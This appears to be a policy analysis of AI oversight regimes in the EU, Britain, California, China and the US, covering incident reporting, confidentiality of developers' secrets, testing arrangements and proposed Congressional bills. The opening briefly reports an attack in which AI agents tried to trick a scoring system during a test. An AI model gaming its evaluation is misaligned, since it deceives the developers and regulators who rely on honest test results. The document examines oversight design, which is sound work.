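If a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer might not have to report the theft. The Hugging Face attack probably wouldn't qualify under the first three headings, because no one died or was injured and there is no sign of damage on that scale. It might qualify under the fourth, since the agents tried to trick the scoring system, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether this deceived the developer and whether it made a catastrophe more likely.

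California's SB 53 is more ambitious about models that companies use internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to describe how they use a model themselves. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither document specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose. A company could send a page of reassurance, and the office would have no power under SB 53 to order a fuller account, though the state could sue if the page was materially misleading.

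The office must limit access to these internal-use reports to staff who need to see them. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, as are incident reports and warnings from employees. The legislature exempted them because they might contain information that could threaten public safety. This is a sensible reason to withhold a description of a working attack, but the exemption covers the whole report, including parts that would do no harm if published.

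Officials can pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the federal government, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The law doesn't restrict what federal agencies do with the reports, which might alarm a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon.

From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on incidents, with anonymous and combined figures. No such report has appeared yet. Anonymity may be hard to maintain because so few companies build frontier models. If the report describes an incident in any detail, journalists may well work out whose it was, so officials might be tempted to keep the report very vague. In the meantime, the public can read the safety frameworks and model reports that developers must publish. Developers may black out sensitive parts, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why,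 and keep the full version for five years.

In California, employees whose job involves managing critical safety risks can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and the company may not retaliate. The attorney general must publish an annual summary of employees' warnings. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections don't cover an engineer in another department or a leak to a newspaper, although other Californian laws may.

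Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the reporting rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. California's penalty would matter little to a large developer, but the lawsuit might matter more, because lawyers could demand documents that SB 53 doesn't entitle officials to see.

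### China's approval system

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models a company builds for research or internal use. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. A company that uses someone else's approved model can usually go through a simpler registration with a provincial office.

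China's cybersecurity standards committee issued detailed requirements for the assessment in 2024, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. The first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system or damage national unity. Others concern discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and privacy.

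The company assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics.

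This assessment mostly covers what a chatbot says to the public. Unlike Britain's Zero Energy test, it doesn't measure whether a model can break into a well-defended network. These measures also wouldn't cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, though a break-in could violate other Chinese laws.

The file a company submits includes its test questions, its rules for labelling training data and a list of blocked keywords. Officials also get access to the service to try it. Under Article 19 of the measures, they can require a company to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. The same article requires officials to keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential.

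Other parts of the state can still use what companies know, despite that duty. A separate regulation from 2021 requires makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The ministry passes the reports to the national computer emergency team and to a centre under the police ministry. Unlike the United States, China has published no procedure for deciding whether a flaw should be repaired or exploited.

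The CAC publishes lists of approved services, with the name of each company and the filing date. By the end of 2024 it had approved 302. It doesn't publish the test results, the applications that failed or the reasons they failed, so an outsider can't tell whether a rejected chatbot was unsafe or just said something embarrassing about a politician. The measures don't set out an appeal process. A company could try to sue under ordinary administrative law, but the Communist Party leads the courts, and the company would be suing a regulator whose approval it needs for its next model.

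### What changes how officials use the information?

Putting a civilian agency in charge of oversight appears to make only a modest difference. All four overseers are civilian, although the CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission. Civilian agencies avoid the temptation that the NSA faces as both tester and hacker. But British law lets officials share information with GCHQ, and California can send incident reports to the federal government. A company can therefore judge where its secrets may end up better from the rules on sharing than from whether the agency is civilian.

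Laws have a clearer effect on what officials can demand than on what they learn. Britain's institute has no legal powers but has tested unreleased models with their safeguards off. The EU's AI Office has extensive powers, but in November it was still asking how many incidents there had been. This comparison may be unfair to the EU, because Britain's institute has existed since 2023 and the AI Office's powers are new. Developers may also cooperate with the institute partly because it can't fine them.

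Particular clauses in a statute can restrain officials. If EU officials go too far, a company can enforce the rules on deletion and the purpose of requests, and can appeal to a court. Britain could adopt similar rules without giving its institute the power to compel anyone. Having a statute isn't enough, however, since China's measures include a duty of confidentiality but also make political obedience part of the test.

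A legal duty to publish would mainly protect the public if a government decided to stop publishing. Britain's institute has probably told people more about what frontier models can do than any of the other three overseers, though no law required it to. But in the US, CAISI also used to publish its assessments, until White House officials told it to stop, and a British minister could give the same instruction at any time. California's duty is safer from political interference but produces much less information, because the office has to combine and anonymise what it releases.

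Much of this section compares written rules because there is little public evidence of how they work in practice. The EU's powers are four months old, and the research exemption could still weaken them considerably. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Britain and China have longer records, but neither publishes enough for outsiders to see how officials handle companies' secrets.

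### Why high trust proves little

Polls can't fill this gap, even in a country as trusting as Singapore, because respondents have very little evidence of what officials do with a developer's secrets.

In China, people may also be afraid to answer honestly. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, asked people directly whether they supported the Communist Party, and more than 90% said yes. They also used list experiments, in which people report how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. One group's list has an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. By this measure, support was between 50% and 70%. A survey reporting high Chinese trust in AI regulation could overstate that trust for the same reason, though this study wasn't about AI.

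People can sincerely trust a regulator because they never hear about its failures. Benifei's complaint and Virkkunen's admission to journalists probably made the AI Office look less competent, but they put pressure on it to do better. The CAC faces much less public criticism of this kind, which may help its reputation without making its officials any more careful with what companies tell them.

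## Which safeguards would reduce the need for blind trust?

People who can't see how officials handle AI companies' secrets can still demand safeguards that make abuse harder or leave evidence of it. No single safeguard protects well against all four dangers, and some reduce one danger but increase another. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Safeguard | Leaks | Misuse | Pressure | Secret rules |
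|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's own systems | Strong | Some | None | None |
| Separating testers from spies and buyers | Some | Strong | Some | None |
| Tiered disclosure | Some | None | Some | Strong |
| Published criteria, deadlines, reasons and court review | None | Some | Strong | Strong |
| Cleared access for legislators and inspectors general | Adds risk | Strong | Some | Some |
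| Penalties for officials | Some | Some | Some | None |
| Whistleblower channels | Adds some risk | Strong | Some | Some |
| Expiry dates | Some | Some | Some | Some |

### Testing without moving the weights

An agency's testers can connect to the developer's servers or work in its offices, so the agency doesn't need its own copy of the weights, which it could lose. The developer's logs of the testers' prompts also discourage misuse.

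A developer can read the test questions and train its next model on them. It could also show testers a safer model than the one it plans to sell. Testers can detect such a swap with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. They watch the developer load the model's weights, then record the hash and compute it again at release. Changing a single weight changes the hash. If the hashes differ, officials may need to test again, though a mismatch doesn't prove cheating, since developers often keep training a model after a test. A match proves only that the weights are the same, and the developer may have changed the filters around them.

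The test questions are harder to protect. For classified tests, the agency and the developer could share a sealed computer that neither can open alone. The developer would load the weights, the agency would load the tests, and they would destroy the drives afterwards. This would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense only for the most sensitive tests.

### Separating testers from spies and buyers

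The NSA could tell CAISI what hostile states are attempting and suggest tests, without getting a helpful-only model or a list of newly discovered flaws in return. Buyers such as the General Services Administration could see the final report but not the raw results.

Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, would do the opposite by making developers give the NSA itself access to models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Most of them do today, and CAISI would struggle to replace the NSA's hackers on its present budget. But that is also an argument for giving a civilian unit more money and clearances. Until then, the NSA could lend CAISI some staff, log what they do, and keep them off offensive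 work on the same software for a year or two afterwards.

### Telling different people different things

Under tiered disclosure, the public might learn what officials tested, the overall result and any mistakes in the setup. Organisations at risk would get advice on protecting themselves, and regulators would see the methods and full findings. Only the testers, the developer and whoever has to fix a problem would see working attacks.

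Officials may be tempted to put everything in the most secret tier. A good rule would require them to list the categories of information they have withheld, with a reason and a review date for each. They could publish details of a software flaw once most users had installed the fix, but might never publish instructions for a weapon. These reviews take staff time, and an adversary can sometimes learn something dangerous by combining published facts that are harmless on their own.

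### Criteria, deadlines and written reasons

With published criteria and quick appeals, a company would concede less to avoid a delay. A deadline helps too, but its effect depends on what happens when officials miss it. If the model stays blocked, officials can pressure the developer by doing nothing, but if the developer may release it, an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government didn't finish in time. A safer version would let officials ask a judge for a short further delay.

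The agency also needs enough staff to meet its deadlines. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and each review takes one team 30 days. The reviews would take 900 team-days, so the agency would need at least three teams working all year, and they would have little slack if several models arrived together.

Written reasons can matter even when officials act in bad faith. The Pentagon's own memo on Anthropic gave Judge Lin evidence of retaliation. Officials will presumably write more carefully next time, but they will still have to give a reason a court can test.

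### What the Constitution requires of a licence

A law that requires approval before release creates a licence. If American courts treated releasing a model as speech, which they have not settled, the licence would need unusually strong procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court ruled that:

1. the censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time;
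2. the censor must prove that the film is unprotected by the First Amendment;
3. the court must decide promptly.

In a 1971 case about obscene imports, the Supreme Court accepted time limits of 14 days for officials to start a case and 60 days for a court to decide it. Anthropic waited 200 days for the Washington appeals court's ruling, so a licensing law that relied on ordinary lawsuits might well be too slow.

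The closest software case concerned Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the export licence he needed was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, partly because the rules lacked the *Freedman* protections. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision set no precedent. Model weights also have a weaker claim to be speech, because nobody reads billions of weights to exchange ideas the way programmers read source code.

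Even if releasing a model isn't speech, the government generally can't take away a company's property or liberty without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard. Officials can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later. In 1988 the Supreme Court let regulators suspend a bank president facing criminal charges because the law required a hearing within 30 days and a decision within another 60.

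Classified evidence complicates any appeal because the company can't respond to what it hasn't seen, even if a judge can read it in private. Letting the company's security-cleared lawyers read it would help, though a few more people would then know the secret.

### Who watches the officials?

Inspectors general and a few legislators should be able to read an agency's records without waiting for a complaint. For AI testing, both the agency and the developer could log what officials do with a model, and an inspector general could compare the logs. An entry missing from either log would be a reason to investigate. Most of these checks require only names, dates and prompts, so the inspector could avoid copying the model's dangerous answers. A committee's senior minority-party member should have the same access as its chair, because the majority may want to protect a president from its own party.

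Legal penalties offer less protection than they appear to. The Trade Secrets Act lets courts imprison a federal employee for up to a year for revealing a company's secrets without authority, and requires the employee's dismissal. But it covers only disclosure, so it might not apply to an official who quietly used a secret to win a concession. Congress could make it an offence to use information from oversight for any other purpose. The law would need an exception for proper warnings, or honest testers might be afraid to report a danger. Prosecutors also work for the government they would be policing, so penalties are more likely to deter a rogue employee than a cabinet secretary.

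A government tester whose boss orders them to pass a flaw to the NSA's hackers needs a way to report the order to someone with the right clearance. Otherwise, they can only stay silent or leak to the press. Company employees need a reporting channel too. Some reports will be wrong, and each one reveals the secret to another person.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, one of four bills described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would publish its criteria for choosing cases and need a majority vote to open one. It would have no power to enforce rules, so it would have less to bargain with than an investigator that can punish.

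Expiry dates make officials justify a power again. They can apply to a law, a hold on a model, or an agency's copy of a company's files. Once the agency deletes its copy, that copy can't leak. But an expiry date can end something useful by accident, as when the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE now relies on lapsed in 2025. A law could reduce this risk by letting the government's powers expire while keeping companies' protections for information they had already shared.

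### Bank examiners

Bank examiners have worked inside large American banks for decades, reading loan files and internal memos. Even the bank generally can't publish the resulting "confidential supervisory information". These confidentiality rules have protected banks from some harm, but not reliably.

In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, discovered that hackers had been reading its officials' emails for well over a year. Some contained sensitive details of banks' finances. Examiners worked inside the banks, but that didn't protect this information once they put it in ordinary email. An AI testing unit that left a model's weights with the developer but emailed a list of jailbreaks would have the same weakness.

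In 2014 an employee of the New York Federal Reserve leaked confidential documents to a former colleague who had joined Goldman Sachs. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and avoided prison. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator and about $36 million to the Federal Reserve. Fining the company that benefits may therefore deter leaks better than prosecuting the official, especially when rivals want an AI developer's secrets.

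Confidentiality has also hidden poor supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The public learned this only afterwards. Bank regulators have a good reason to keep such warnings secret, because publishing one could start a bank run. AI developers have no depositors, so the case for publishing warnings about them is stronger.

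Secrecy also made regulatory pressure harder to judge. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, sent letters asking more than 20 banks to pause or limit their cryptocurrency business. Its inspector general revealed that the letters existed, and a firm working for the cryptocurrency company Coinbase went to court to get copies. Supporters considered the letters prudent supervision, while critics saw an attack on a lawful industry. The banks couldn't freely publish them. An AI oversight law should not copy this rule. It could require secrecy from officials but let a developer describe what they asked of it, except for details that would help an attacker.

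### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, limits inspectors to requesting the minimum information they need. A country can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to read them. A later protocol allows "managed access", which lets a country shield sensitive equipment if inspectors can still get the answers they need. These arrangements are a close precedent for testing a model on its developer's servers.

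There appears to be no publicly known case of an IAEA inspector stealing nuclear designs. The industry's best-known thief was Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a contractor to the European company Urenco in the 1970s and took enrichment designs to Pakistan. The IAEA has been much less successful at protecting its reports. Journalists often obtain its confidential reports on Iran within hours of the agency sending them to member governments. Dozens of governments get these reports, so many more people see them than need to see a design.

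Weapons inspections in Iraq show how oversight can be misused. In the 1990s a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, searched the country for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. That December the UN replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. This history is a reason to be careful about lending NSA staff to CAISI, even with good logs.

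The regulation of American nuclear power plants is a better model of openness. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at each operating plant, and the commission publishes most of their reports while withholding security details. CAISI could probably publish reports on chatbots in the same way.

### The three bills in Congress

Three proposals would turn parts of the current American system into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

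| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor or sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Federal standards | None that are binding | Approval needed before release | Models must meet government standards |
| Main protection against officials | Public rule-making | Testers outside government | Due process, according to its sponsors |
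| Main weakness | No whistleblower channel in the July version | Officials can block a model by delaying | Emergency powers arrive before most of the rules |

All three would put the regulator outside the NSA. But the Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models, so the choice of department does little to reduce pressure.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed procedures. Officials would have to publish draft rules and take comments. They would write rules for submitting sensitive reports securely and protecting trade secrets, and could set standards for justifying redactions. Testing organisations would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry.

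The July version protects less well against the government itself. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so developers' safety plans wouldn't have to cover official misuse that a lawyer had approved. One new official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the testers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the job in a single line among its definitions. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive some reports, which would give more people a chance to catch abuse but also to leak.

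The bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The revised bill would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but its text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

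The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. A statute would at least give courts a standard for judging decisions. But the Act is also the proposal most vulnerable to a *Freedman* challenge, and without a firm deadline it would give officials the most leverage. Its use of independent testers is consistent with Schiff's (2026) September argument for monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

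The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank examination because government evaluators would test models inside companies, which would help keep the weights there. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises due process and "targeted emergency authority". But the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Congress could fix this by requiring written reasons and quick appeals from the first emergency order.

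Neither the sponsors' announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues describes penalties for officials who misuse information, or a ban on telling spies about software flaws. Campaigners have also concentrated on companies. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent the Senate a list of minimum demands, all about binding standards, independent audits and state powers. Legislators could add protections against misuse by officials without weakening any of those measures.

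The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Democrats will have more power in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry.

### A flaw in banking software

Suppose a CAISI tester, working on a developer's servers, finds that an unreleased model can find serious flaws in software that thousands of banks use to send payments. The software's maker can fix the flaws, but the model will still be able to find others. This timetable is one way to handle the flaws.

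| When | Who learns | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | The developer's security team and the tester's supervisor | The full finding, so they can confirm it and restrict the model |
| Within a day | The software's maker | Full technical details |
| Within a day | The Treasury and CISA | The product, the severity and the date, without the attack method |
| Day 3 | Bank regulators and affected banks | Steps to protect themselves, such as turning off a feature |
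| Day 7 | The inspector general and senior legislators from both parties | A log of who knows what, and since when |
| When the fix is ready, with a target of day 45 | The public | The fix and how urgent it is |
| 30 days after the fix | The public | Technical details and the date of each earlier step |

Officials should tell the maker before the banks because only the maker can repair the software. If four organisations hold the full details and each has a 1% yearly chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak over 45 days is about 0.5%. If officials also told 4,000 banks, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a leak, the total would rise to about 39%. The yearly chances are invented and the calculation treats leaks as independent, but the example shows why banks should get protective advice before the full details.

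The 45-day target matches the usual disclosure policy of the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles software flaws. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. If the maker needed longer, it could get an extension with written reasons. If criminals used the flaw, CISA should warn everyone immediately. Bank regulators would also have to check that banks installed the fix, because WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw it used.

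The NSA would get the same protective advice as the banks. The government would tell the maker of the affected product about every flaw found through oversight, without a vote on whether to keep the flaw secret. If CAISI delayed, the AI developer should be free to warn the maker directly.

Officials would decide separately whether to hold back the model. They should first check whether models already on sale can find the same flaws, because if so, holding this one back would achieve little. If they do hold it, they should give the developer written reasons within three days and tell the public that a model is on hold because of its hacking ability. They can withhold the name of the payment software until it is fixed. Meanwhile, the software's maker and other suppliers of banking software could use the model as trusted partners to look for more flaws. Suppliers to small banks should qualify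 on the same published terms as suppliers to large ones.

The inspector general would compare the developer's log with CAISI's to find anyone who kept asking about payment software after the tests ended. The inspector should also check whether officials who knew about the flaws traded the maker's shares, since American insider-trading law covers federal employees. If the developer thought the hold was unjustified, a judge would review it within days.

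### Would safeguards slow urgent action?

Most of these safeguards can operate after an emergency order, so a government would not have to wait for a hearing if it had only hours to stop a dangerous model. Officials could halt the model immediately, give written reasons within a day and defend the order before a judge within three days. The halt would end automatically unless the judge extended it. In the Fable 5 case, this would have allowed the Friday evening shutdown and forced the government to show its evidence early the following week.

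Some delay is unavoidable. An agency that has to write down its reasons may hesitate, and a judge may wrongly allow a dangerous model to be released. Officials can also act too late if the law makes them wait for an emergency. Fathom (2026), which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to have the power to make companies close gaps in their safety measures before a catastrophe is imminent. This power would need careful limits, because officials could also use it to pressure companies earlier.

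A badly drafted emergency power can fail even when officials act quickly. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers, and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the law might not have applied.

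### What if the government ignores the rules?

A determined government can ignore many of these safeguards, and passing another rule would not guarantee compliance. Trump dismissed inspectors general without the legally required notice, and the White House told CAISI to stop publishing. Despite the executive order's disclaimer about licensing, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after officials gave the "green light", according to the Center for American Progress.

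Safeguards that don't depend on officials' cooperation would be most reliable. An agency can't copy model weights stored on a developer's servers without breaking in or forcing the developer to hand them over. It also can't quietly delete the developer's logs, or easily stop the developer from telling the public about an improper demand. These protections fail if the developer is helping with the abuse, so legislators and independent assessors also need access.

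Rules can also help when a government breaks them, because courts and opponents can point to a clear violation. Congress could also make a hold on a model end automatically if officials withheld their reasons or missed a court deadline. Officials who ignored the procedure would then lose the hold, provided the company was willing to release the model without their approval.
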